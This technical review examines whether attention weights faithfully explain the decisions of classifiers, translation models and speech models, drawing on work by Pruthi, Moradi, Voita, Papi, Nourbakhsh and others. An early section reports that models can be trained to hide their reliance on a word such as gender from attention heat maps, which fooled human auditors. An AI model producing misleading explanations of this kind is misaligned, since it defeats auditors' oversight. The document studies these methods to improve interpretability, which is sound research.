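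In a test with people, three graduate students read biographies that a classifier had labelled "physician" or "surgeon", partly on the basis of gender, with the words highlighted according to the weights. With ordinary weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced 0%, and they rated the highlighting nearly as trustworthy as before (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Weights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also led to 0%, but the students rated the highlighting only 1.00, because most of the weight fell on a single uninformative word. Three people is a very small sample, though their answers agreed almost perfectly.

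Unlike the other teams, Pruthi and colleagues also tested tasks other than classification. They trained recurrent encoder-decoder models and penalised the weight on the source word that corresponds to each output word. In artificial tasks, such as writing a sequence backwards, the experimenter knows that word for certain. For English-to-German translation of image captions, they took it from the program fast-align.

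| | Reversal: accuracy | Reversal: weight on the right word | Translation: BLEU | Translation: weight on the aligned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 94.1% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Mild penalty | 100% | 27.6% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Strong penalty | 99.8% | 0.01% | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform weights | 88.1% | 4.7% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 84.1% | 0% | 14.9 | 0% |

For reversal, almost all the weight could be moved off the right word with hardly any loss in performance. The loss was larger for translation, where the strong penalty lowered the score by 3.8 BLEU points, even though the ordinary model had put only a fifth of its weight on the aligned word. The translation result is weaker evidence than the reversal result because of this drop and because the model may need words other than the aligned one.

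Models that differed only in their random seed escaped the penalty in different ways. In some, the weights were one or two positions away from the right word, and in others, all the weight was on the first hidden state.

These results prove that a developer can deliberately train a model to have misleading attention weights, but not that the weights mislead after ordinary training, which includes no such penalty. Still, the off-by-one pattern closely resembles the one Koehn and Knowles found in a German-to-English model that nobody had trained to deceive. The result is damaging for audits regardless of how often weights mislead by accident, because a regulator who sees only the heat map can't tell which training objective produced it.

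### What the alternatives count against

The debate conflates two possibilities. A second model might make the same predictions with different importance weights, or the same model might have made the same prediction even if its importance weights had been different.

The existence of a second model is weak evidence against faithfulness. Two models can reach the same answers in different ways, much as Rudin argued that an imitation of COMPAS may use race when COMPAS does not. The ordinary model of film reviews and its adversary could each have weights that correctly describe how that model works. Those weights would explain why the model called a review negative, even if they didn't show what makes a review negative.

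Alternative weights within one model are a more serious problem, and how serious depends on how we interpret the weights. A row of weights correctly records what went into the weighted sum, regardless of what other rows would have produced. But people usually read a heat map as showing that the prediction depended more on the highlighted word than on the rest, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If most of the weight could move from the position of "waste" to that of "was" without changing the output, the claim is false of those two hidden states.

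If explanations need not be exclusive, a weaker claim can still hold, that the highlighted states were enough for the prediction. The invented classifier, for example, looks for "excellent" or "superb". If a review contains both, an explanation that points only to "excellent" is incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation, but they grant that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one.

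Attention weights can still be one possible explanation of a prediction, but non-uniqueness undermines them as importance scores. If the states at several positions would each have been enough for the prediction, a weight of 0.9 on one and 0.01 on another doesn't mean that the first mattered 90 times as much, or even that it mattered more. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing attention doesn't reveal how the model connects inputs to outputs, and they advise caution to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation".

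A stricter definition of faithfulness has since supported their objection that weights can't be swapped freely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions, and counts only interventions that training has prepared the model for. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a classifier for shuffled or zeroed weights, so these tests would not count.

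The objection is weaker against the main results than it seems, though. Unfamiliar weights are more likely to change a prediction than to preserve it, so when the prediction stays the same, it probably is insensitive to the weights. The shuffled rows are especially hard to dismiss because nobody chose them for their effect on the output, unlike the searched rows, which an optimiser used all the available freedom to find.

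### From recurrent classifiers to Transformers

Most of the evidence comes from recurrent encoders. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that these studies dealt largely with encoder models and classification. The figures from the correlations, the removal results and the four tests cannot be applied to Transformers. The reasoning still applies, because Transformer encoders also mix context, and BERT's performance under the penalty is direct evidence that a Transformer can rely heavily on a word while giving it a small weight.

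Recent reviews differ on how much this matters. Mondal and Jagtap think the alternative weights fundamentally undermine raw attention as a causal explanation, although they acknowledge that people still find it useful for debugging. They write about the Transformer, which Jain and Wallace did not test.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift from reading weights to removing whole heads and measuring the effect. It reports that when Michel and colleagues did this in 2019, most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little, and the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Removing heads avoids the question of whether weights are meaningful, but not the problem of redundancy. If two heads do the same job, removing only one has little effect, just as with "excellent" and "superb".

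The answer may also depend on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights were much more informative for tasks with pairs of texts than for classifying a single text. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) finds the debate unresolved and concludes that attention comes with no guarantees across tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter's summary of the dispute, *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (AIhub, 2020), also warned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to test their own models.

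Researchers still build on the importance reading. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, present a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. For each law, the model computes separate attention weights over the sentences of the case description. When it predicts a law, the researchers take the sentences with the largest weights to be the ones most responsible. This design avoids some of the problems because the model encodes each sentence separately, so the sentences don't mix, and each candidate law has its own row of weights, unlike the candidate words in a translation model. But the weights still leave out the read-out, so a sentence with a large weight could be evidence against the law.

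Translation at least passes Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, since it needs attention. Uniform weights lowered the BLEU score of Pruthi and colleagues' translation model by 5.9 points, whereas they made almost no difference to the news classifiers. But Serrano and Smith's removal test would need changes before anyone could apply it to translation. There are thousands of candidate words at each step, so almost any disturbance might change which word is chosen, and Serrano and Smith expected that counting changed decisions would be too crude a measure.

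## Does a translation change when the weights are changed?

The classifiers that kept their predictions under shuffled weights made one decision per input, often between two classes. A translation model chooses among tens of thousands of candidates for every token it writes. It can also rely on the tokens it has already written. After "ladies and", a decoder may well write "gentlemen" whatever its cross-attention weights are. So if a word stays the same when the weights change, either the weights pointed to the wrong part of the source or the prediction hardly depended on the source.

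The amount of change also matters, but a ruined translation doesn't show how many of its words depended directly on their own weights. If altered weights produce a wrong word near the start of a sentence, that word enters the prefix and affects everything after it.

### Whole translations

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) altered the weights throughout the output and scored the result, for both recurrent classifiers and recurrent English-German translation models.

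| | Ordinary weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News topics, accuracy | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News commentary, BLEU | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Shuffling left the caption translator with a BLEU score of 1.6, too low for its translations to be useful. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights of a Transformer, which did some of the most damage in cross-attention. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaces the learned self-attention of a Transformer with fixed patterns and gets translations of similar quality. It concludes that self-attention is not crucial compared with cross-attention.

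Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by what the weights depend on. In a classifier, each weight depends only on the text being weighted, so it works like a gate that lets more or less of each vector through. In translation, it also depends on the decoder's state. They conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in tasks like translation but not in classification. Their results are more convincing than this argument, since a gate that shut out most words would still show which vectors got through. Their check with human judges also covered reviews and question answering, not translation. The collapse in BLEU shows that a translator needs its weights, which is a much weaker claim than that the largest weight in a row explains the output word.

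### One word at a time

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) trained a German-to-English model with a two-layer recurrent (LSTM) encoder and decoder, one row of attention weights per output token, and a vocabulary of 50,000. For each token of its translations, they changed the attention weights at that step only, kept the preceding output tokens fixed, and checked whether the model would still produce the same token.

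Moradi and colleagues changed the weights in three ways so that the position with the largest weight no longer outweighed the others. The first shuffles the weights at random so that a different position has the largest. The second makes all weights equal. The third removes the largest weight by setting that position's score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the other positions share its weight. They argue that if the output word stays the same under any of these changes, the original weights cannot justify it, because contradictory weights would have justified it equally well.

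In one sentence, the model wrote "accessible" with most of its weight on the German "verfügbar" ("accessible"). It still wrote "accessible" when "verfügbar" was given no weight and "alle" ("everyone") was given the most.

| Weights at the step tested | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Kept under at least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
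| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |
| All weight on the last hidden state | 20% | 2% |
| All weight on the state that had the most | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the others made equal | 86% | 86% |

(Function words are words such as "the" and "of". Moradi and colleagues also count punctuation and the end mark among them, and by coincidence they made up 68% of the output as well.)

About 53% of all tokens stayed the same under at least one of the three changes. This is a lower bound, because other weights might have preserved more. The results for function words clearly contradict Serrano and Smith's worry that, with so many candidate words, almost any disturbance would change the choice. But the test only records which word ranks first, so "accessible" could drop from a probability of 0.95 to 0.40 and still count as unaffected.

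For content words, the lower half of the table is more favourable to attention than the 21% suggests. Keeping only the hidden state with the largest weight preserved 83% of them, removing its weight changed 85%, and equalising all the other weights changed only 14%. So the top position usually mattered a great deal, while the distribution of the remaining weight mattered little. This is fairly good evidence that the peak of a row marks the most important hidden state when the model writes a content word, but not that it marks the most important source word, given context mixing. Nor is the peak a reliable guide, since about one content word in five survived and a heat map doesn't show which ones.

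### "Of course" and the end of the sentence

Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two classes to function words relying more on the prefix. Their lists of individual words fit this. The end mark stayed the same in 94% of cases, "be" in 91% and "of" in 87%. Among content words, "bit" stayed the same in 88% of cases and "course" in 87%, probably because they often complete "a little bit" and "of course". "States" stayed the same more often than "united", in 73% of cases against 62%.

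When a model leaves out part of a sentence, a common cause is that it writes the end mark too early. Moradi and colleagues advise developers against using the attention weights to diagnose this error, since the weights at that step make so little difference.

But the prefix can't be the whole explanation. When they set all the weights to zero, so that the decoder received nothing from the source at that step, only 9% of function words stayed the same, and all of those were commas. Some of the change may come from giving the decoder a context vector unlike any in its training. Still, 53% stayed the same with a plain average of the hidden states, which suggests that many function words need some information from the source but not from any particular position. That information is probably spread over several hidden states, as it was in the classifiers.

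### Training the decoder to depend on the weights

Two years later the same team turned the test into a score. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, define the faithfulness of a model $M$ as

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{number of output tokens that pass the stress tests}}{\text{number of output tokens}}$$

A token passes a test if it changes when the weights do. The stress tests use the three weight changes from 2019, except that the shuffling is now repeated several times until the token changes, which makes that test easier to pass. As Jacovi and Goldberg advise, the score is a matter of degree and uses neither human judgement nor reference alignments.

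An ordinary German-to-English model passed all three tests on 76% of its content words and 32% of its function words. The pass rate was 84% for numerals, 63% for nouns, 47% for verbs and 13% for particles. A numeral is hard to guess from the words before it, so the decoder has to get it from the source.

Counting changed words gives no gradient to train on, so Moradi and colleagues added a substitute to the training loss:

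$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(\hat y \mid x, c')$$

The first term is the usual translation loss for the correct translation $y$. In the second, $\hat y$ is the word the model chose with its own weights and $c'$ is the context vector that the altered weights produce. Training minimises the sum, so it lowers the probability of the original word under the altered weights. As that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the second term falls from about −0.1 to about −2.3. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the objective caps the reduction in loss from this term at 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.08. The full objective mixes all three alterations, with the most emphasis on removing the largest weight.

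The new objective worked badly when used from the start of training, because a model that can't yet translate has no sensible choices to preserve. The models were therefore trained normally first and then fine-tuned with it.

| | Content words passing all tests | Function words passing all tests | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, ordinary | 78% | 33% | 19.7 |
| Czech to English, fine-tuned | 89% | 82% | 20.4 |
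| German to English, ordinary | 76% | 32% | 24.9 |
| German to English, fine-tuned | 89% | 86% | 25.2 |

The BLEU scores are averages of three training runs, and the ordinary models got the same amount of extra training. The gains are small, but translation quality did not suffer. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the objective keeps the decoder from relying too heavily on the prefix. For example, the German "es ist alles hier" means "it's all here", but the ordinary model wrote "it's all right", a very common continuation of "it's all", and still did so when the weights were changed. The fine-tuned model wrote "it's all here".

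They also tried the more obvious remedy of sharpening the weights, using a penalty on spreading them out. The penalty roughly halved the spread but did not improve faithfulness on either language pair, and for Czech content words the score fell from 78% to 73%. Sharper weights make a heat map look more decisive, but they did not make these models depend more on the most heavily weighted source word. The fine-tuned models, in contrast, had slightly more diffuse weights than the ordinary ones.

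Pruthi and colleagues had used an extra loss term to weaken the connection between weights and outputs, and Moradi and colleagues used one to strengthen it. Both results show that the connection depends on training, not just on the architecture. The higher scores should be discounted somewhat, however, because the models were fine-tuned on the same tests used to evaluate them. A decoder could learn to detect unnatural weights and output a different word, without relying more on the most heavily weighted position in normal use. There is some evidence against this, since fine-tuning on shuffled weights alone raised the share of Czech-to-English function words that passed the uniform test from 48% to 97%. But all three tests disturb the weights in similar ways, which weakens this evidence. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, so the improved weights do not explain the original model's outputs.

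All of these models have a single row of weights per word. Moradi (2020) explains in *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, a master's thesis behind the 2021 paper, that this simpler case should be studied before the many heads of a Transformer. Heads may differ in faithfulness, and it is not obvious how to combine them into one score. The team expected larger models to do worse on the measure, because a stronger decoder is better at guessing the next word without the source.

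### The end mark as a control

In the Transformers that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained, weight on the end mark usually adds almost nothing to the sum. How much this holds back the source is easy to work out. Let $w$ be the weight on the end mark and suppose its value vector is exactly zero. The output of the attention head is then

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j = (1 - w)\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the value vectors of the real words. With the toy weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the head passes on 40% of that average. If the end mark's weight rises to 0.9 and the other two keep their proportions, the head passes on 10%, and the prefix counts for more.

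This helps explain many of the alignment errors. In the layer that aligned best, 60.6% of the errors fell into three categories in which a word is linked to the end mark or the final full stop. One category consists of the later pieces of split words. For example, the name "Burtone" is split into "bur", "t" and "one". By Ferrando and Costa-jussà's measure of influence, "bur" depended almost entirely on the source, while the next pieces also depended on the pieces before them. Similarly, in the phrase "begin by thanking", "by" depended mainly on the prefix, especially "begin".

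A row might put 0.9 on the end mark when the model writes "gentlemen". Moradi's test would remove that weight, making the contribution of the real source words ten times as large. If the model still writes "gentlemen", the test counts the row as unfaithful. On Ferrando and Costa-jussà's reading, the same row correctly showed that the source had little to do with the word.

### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

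To check such a reading, one needs a separate measure of how much the source contributed. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, obtained one with layer-wise relevance propagation. This post-hoc method starts from the score of the word the model favours and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs to that layer. Nothing gets lost or added on the way, so the shares of all the source and prefix tokens add up to the whole:

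$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Voita and colleagues divide a unit's relevance only among the inputs that push it up. If a unit receives 3, 1 and −2, the first input gets three quarters of its relevance, the second gets a quarter and the third gets nothing. They also tried counting negative evidence equally, but gave it up because the resulting heat maps didn't look reasonable. That is a judgement of plausibility, and their percentages are only as trustworthy as the rule it led them to choose.

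They applied the method to English-to-French Transformers, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end mark, which agrees with how well end marks survived in the recurrent model. When they replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even when the false prefix was a single token. They connect this to hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text mostly unrelated to the source.

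Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its tokens. So did a model trained with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model generates and so exposes it to imperfect prefixes. Within a single training run, the source's relative contribution first fell and later rose. The finding about data complicates Moradi's expectation that stronger models will neglect their source, although Voita and colleagues varied the amount of data and not the size of the model.

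Voita and colleagues found that the end mark had more influence over a whole translation than any other source token, which seems to contradict Ferrando and Costa-jussà. This may be because Voita and colleagues traced influence all the way back to the input. The end mark can affect the hidden states of other words inside the encoder, and by attracting weight it can affect how much the decoder receives from them. Its value vector measures only what its own position adds. This explanation is a guess, because the teams studied different models and language pairs.

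The pattern reappears in large language models that translate. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied a related method, ALTI, to the general-purpose model LLaMA-2 and to Tower, a version of it trained further for translation. In the Tower models, the prefix again gained influence as it grew, and the source lost some near the end. A low source contribution predicted Tower's hallucinations well. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, its detection score was 97.3 for German to English and 88.7 for English to Russian. For LLaMA-2, the score was 52.3. Tower's hallucinations were mostly copies of example translations in the prompt, and LLaMA-2's were not, so the signal's reliability seems to depend on the kind of failure.

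*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) strengthens the source text's influence on a language model's translation by recomputing attention over a small window of source words near the one that probably comes next.

### "Cannot reliably explain" and "largely explain"

The 2019 paper by Moradi and colleagues concludes that attention "cannot reliably explain" a translation model's decisions, while the title of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's paper says that attention weights "largely explain" them.

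| | Moradi and colleagues | Ferrando and Costa-jussà |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Recurrent, one row of weights per word | Transformer, six layers with four heads each |
| What they changed | The weights at one step | The input vectors, by adding a little noise |
| What the weights should explain | Which source position the word depended on | How far the word depended on the source or the prefix |

The last row explains most of the conflict. Both papers find that function words often depend on the prefix. Moradi and colleagues treat this as evidence against the weights, which always seem to attribute the output to the source, while Ferrando and Costa-jussà treat it as evidence for the weights, because in their model the weight falls on a token that contributes nothing. In either case, the weights don't show which source word led to "for".

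The difference in architecture also limits how widely each conclusion applies. Moradi and colleagues did not measure value vectors, so there is no evidence that a recurrent model uses its end mark this way. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked mainly at the average of the heads in one layer, which they picked because it agreed best with human alignments.

"Largely" is also too strong for the evidence. If weight on the closing tokens reliably showed that a word came from the prefix, it should appear for determiners such as "the" as well as for prepositions. The two classes behaved much alike in Moradi's German-to-English model, where 35% of determiners and 30% of prepositions and similar words passed the stress tests. In the Transformer, about half of the prepositions and similar words had most of their weight on the closing tokens, but only 9.4% of determiners did. Perhaps the Transformer takes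 its determiners from the source. Otherwise the signal misses a very common class of words. Running the stress tests on that Transformer would help to decide, because if its determiners do come from the source, they should change with the weights far more often than prepositions do.

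## Do the weights agree with importance measured by other methods?

Moradi's stress tests and Voita's relevance shares both take extra computation after the prediction. Anyone willing to do that computation could skip the attention weights and compute importance scores directly. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why researchers don't do so, since many methods exist for this purpose.

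They reviewed the debate about classifiers and found that the goal was usually to identify the input words that mattered most to a prediction. The intended user was seldom named but seemed to be a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. For this goal and user, they saw no good argument for attention. Gradients and removal typically cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, after the model has mixed each word's representation with its context. They also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since developers may as well use gradients directly if gradients are the standard.

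Bastings and Filippova don't object to studying what attention does inside a network, and they agree that attention may be a useful explanation for other users. In one experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with supervised attention (weights trained to match given targets) than with ordinary or random weights.

### What the better answer costs

The usual defence of attention is that it needs no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which is still very fast. That is a good answer for a classifier, but a translation model needs a backward pass for every output token, and a plain gradient may not be good enough. Ding and colleagues had to average gradients over 30 noisy copies of the input before their alignments beat those from attention. A 20-token translation would therefore need 600 gradients.

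In speech models, importance scores can take far longer to compute than attention weights. Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with SPES, which measures importance by masking parts of the recording. On one graphics processor, their smallest model transcribed about three hours of English in roughly 2.5 minutes and produced the attention weights in the same run. Computing the importance scores took about 27 hours, some 650 times as long. For their largest model, running the model took 3 to 6.5 minutes and computing the scores took 6 to 8 days.

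Whether speed is a good reason to use attention depends on which alternative one trusts. Papi and colleagues chose SPES, the slow method, because they consider gradient-based scores less reliable for speech. A developer who is satisfied with gradients would gain little from attention, but SPES is too slow in practice to run on every recording.

### Choosing a standard

Attribution methods also disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say what attention should agree with. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure. Bastings and Filippova separate sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, which is how much the actual input added to the output. A plain gradient measures the first. Gradient times input measures the second, and so does a method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at $m$ points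 between a baseline $b$ and the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_j} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

The invented review with both "excellent" and "superb" shows why someone might want to average the gradient, since gradient times input gives both words 0. Integrated gradients averages it as the two words go together from absent to fully present. The score rises until each word is half present and then stays at the cap, so the gradient for each word is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each word therefore gets 0.5.

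Real models often produce such disagreements. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, extracted three kinds of map from ready-made translation models for four language pairs and kept only the strongest link in each row. The first kind used the average of the cross-attention weights, the second used the size of the gradient, and the third used value zeroing. Value zeroing replaces one token's value vector with zeros, keeps the queries and keys as they are, and measures how much the resulting representation changes.

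| Methods compared | Links in common |
|---|---|
| Attention and value zeroing | 57–67% |
| Attention and gradient | 22–25% |
| Value zeroing and gradient | 14–16% |

Attention agrees poorly with gradients, but value zeroing agrees with them even less, and attention agrees fairly well with value zeroing. The low correlations that Jain and Wallace found between attention and gradients are therefore weaker evidence against attention, because two methods designed to measure importance can disagree at least as much. But this disagreement doesn't support attention either, because when the standards conflict, a low score against one of them leaves open whether attention measures importance.

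The measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. Jain and Wallace compared rankings with Kendall's τ, but Papi and colleagues argue that rank measures are too sensitive to small differences among features that hardly matter. Suppose only two words in a ten-word text are important, and two methods agree on which they are and in what order, but rank the other eight at random. Of the 45 pairs of words, 17 include an important word and are in the same order in both rankings. The other 28 cancel out on average, so τ is about 17/45, or 0.38. Jain and Wallace reported roughly this value for film review sentences, so a τ that low can occur even when two methods fully agree on the important words.

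### Twenty thousand maskings

Papi and colleagues therefore used Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and not just their order. They trained three speech models from scratch. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them.

The input to such a model is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers for how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. SPES divides the grid into patches with similar energy. It then sets each patch to zero with a probability of 0.5, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this 20,000 times. For each output token, with the preceding tokens held fixed, it records how far the probabilities have moved:

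$$\text{KL}\big(P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)\;\|\;P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the original spectrogram and $\tilde X$ the masked one. The importance of a patch is calculated from the changes recorded when it was masked. This standard favors attention because, like a row of attention weights, it covers the probabilities of all candidate tokens at once and has no negative scores.

Papi and colleagues made a second map by zeroing each of the encoder's hidden states with a probability of 0.7, instead of zeroing patches of sound. This map tests one claim in the importance reading, that a larger weight means the hidden state mattered more. The input map tests the other claim, that the hidden state can stand in for the sound at its position.

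| Average of all heads and layers | Correlation with input importance | Correlation with hidden-state importance |
|---|---|---|
| English transcription, smallest model | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English transcription, two larger models | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Italian transcription | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.57 |
| English to Italian | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.66, 0.68 |
| Italian to English | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.63 |

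Agreement with the hidden states is higher in every row, as expected if context mixing separates positions from sounds. Papi and colleagues attribute the gap, which ranges from 0.03 to 0.18, to mixing. Some of it could also come from how they made the two maps, since they masked patches of sound for one and zeroed whole vectors for the other.

Single heads correlated poorly with input importance. In the smallest model, their correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, and the first two layers were close to useless. Averaging the heads of the last layer gave 0.59, and averaging all heads across all layers gave 0.58. Averaging can hide differences between heads, but here the averages correlated better with importance than any single head did. Papi and colleagues suggest that developers who take timestamps from a single head or layer should also try averaging.

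### How much is half?

Papi and colleagues call cross-attention "half explanation" in their title because they read the correlations as shares. On their account, attention covers 49% to 63% of the importance of the input and 52% to 75% of that of the hidden states. But the square of a correlation, rather than the correlation itself, is the share of variance that a straight-line fit can account for, which would be about 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the hidden states. Even variance is not the same as importance. If one map equalled the other plus a constant, the correlation would be 1, although every position with no importance in the first map would have some in the second.

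The correlations also depend on the settings of the standard. In tests on the smallest model, Papi and colleagues varied the probability of zeroing a hidden state, and the correlation with attention was 0.54 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.75 at 0.7. When they compressed the spectrogram scores along time and frequency, taking the maximum gave a correlation of 0.57 and taking the average gave 0.46. They chose the settings whose maps did best in a separate deletion test. In both cases, the best map was also the one most similar to attention, so a better standard might agree more closely with attention.

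Some of the agreement between cross-attention and SPES could arise because both locate the moment when a word is spoken, which is what word alignment measures. Most of a recording has nothing to do with any given word, so both maps are close to zero nearly everywhere and peak around that moment. A map that only marked those moments might also correlate quite well with SPES. In one example, cross-attention correctly followed the reversed word order when the model translated "cheap money" as "denaro a buon mercato". In the same sentence, it put a little weight for the opening words, "È solo", on a later stretch of sound that had no importance in either map.

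The deletion test, which doesn't rely on correlations, blanks out the most important moments according to a map, 5% at a time, and measures how quickly the transcription deteriorates. On the smallest model, attention scored 41.2 (higher is better). The full SPES map scored 91.3, but it can also pick out frequencies, while attention gives only one number per moment. When reduced to one number per moment, the SPES map scored 52.9. About three quarters of the 50-point gap therefore comes from attention's lack of frequency detail, and the remaining 12 points are the fairer measure of how much worse the attention weights are. This comparison may still favour SPES somewhat, because the test blanks out sound by setting it to zero, as SPES does when it computes its scores.

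### Teaching a student with heat maps

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues got a very different ranking for text translation, with attention near the top. They reasoned that a map that captures how a model's outputs depend on its inputs should help a second model produce the right outputs.

Their teachers were two existing translation models, Marian-MT and the much larger mBART. For each sentence pair, they computed a map of scores between source and target tokens with eight different methods. They then trained a new student model on 220,000 pairs and mixed the map into its attention, just before the softmax:

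$$\text{softmax}\big(f(A, E)\big)\,V$$

Here $A$ contains the student's own attention scores and $E$ is the teacher's map, rescaled so that each column runs from 0 to 1. The function $f$ either adds, multiplies or averages the two, or discards $A$. Multiplying worked best. The table shows BLEU scores for students whose encoder self-attention was multiplied by maps from Marian-MT.

| Map given to the student | German to English | French to English | Arabic to English |
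|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Random numbers | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient times hidden state | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |

With mBART as the teacher, value zeroing beat attention on all three language pairs. Adding mBART's attention map to the student's scores lowered German-to-English BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0. mBART's attention weights fall mostly on the last source token, whatever the output word, so the map helps little unless the student's scores are multiplied by it.

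The ranking partly reflects where each method measures importance. The attention map is an average over all layers, while most of the gradient maps describe only the input vectors. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the same gradient times input formula to the encoder's final hidden states instead of the input vectors, the resulting map helped the student more on every language pair. They also took the length of each gradient vector, which removes the sign, so a word that counted against the output looks the same as one that supported it.

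### What the maps reveal about the answer

A BLEU score of 68.7 is suspiciously high for a model trained on 220,000 sentences. The student receives a map at test time too, which the teacher computes from the source and the human reference translation, and BLEU compares the student's output with that same reference. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an "oracle" setting and treat the scores as relative indicators of explanation quality, not as measures of how well the student translates.

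The relative scores are affected too. A map has one column for each token of the reference, so it reveals how long the reference is and which source word each part of it belongs with. If the source is "zone économique européenne", a sharp map shows that the English puts these words in reverse order. BLEU rewards a translation for matching the reference's word order, so a method can do well just by producing clear alignments. Random maps and simple diagonal maps both lowered the scores, so not every map helps, but any good alignment still might.

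The 2025 study contains a more revealing control, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues used it to find out what linguistic information the maps contain. They built maps that mark every pair of source and target tokens with the same part of speech, such as two nouns, and gave these to students in the same way.

| BLEU | No map | Gradient | Attention | Value zeroing | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
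| French to English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish to Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| German to English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English to Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

The part-of-speech map doesn't explain any model, because nobody consulted a model's decisions to make it. It still beat all three explanations on two of the four language pairs. What it does contain is information about the reference, namely where its nouns and verbs are. A test that a map can pass without describing a model is not a test of faithfulness. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the part-of-speech maps can mark several links in a row and the others only one.)

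The maps help in the encoder's self-attention, which is also strange because rows and columns there both stand for source positions, so a column about the third English word applies to the third source token. Cross-attention is the natural place for a map between source and target, but when Nourbakhsh and colleagues put the attention map there, BLEU fell in all twelve combinations of language pair and operation, by up to 27 points. They suspect that the student sometimes departs from the reference translation as it writes, after which the columns no longer match its words. In the encoder, the whole map is available before the student writes its first word. This explanation is plausible and fits the suspicion that the student uses the map as a preview of the answer.

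They also ran a version aimed at faithfulness, in which the student must reproduce the teacher's translation instead of the human one. Attention raised German-to-English BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4, and attention and value zeroing again did best. The teacher's translation is the right target for an explanation of the teacher, but the leak remains because the map now comes from the same translation that the student must reproduce.

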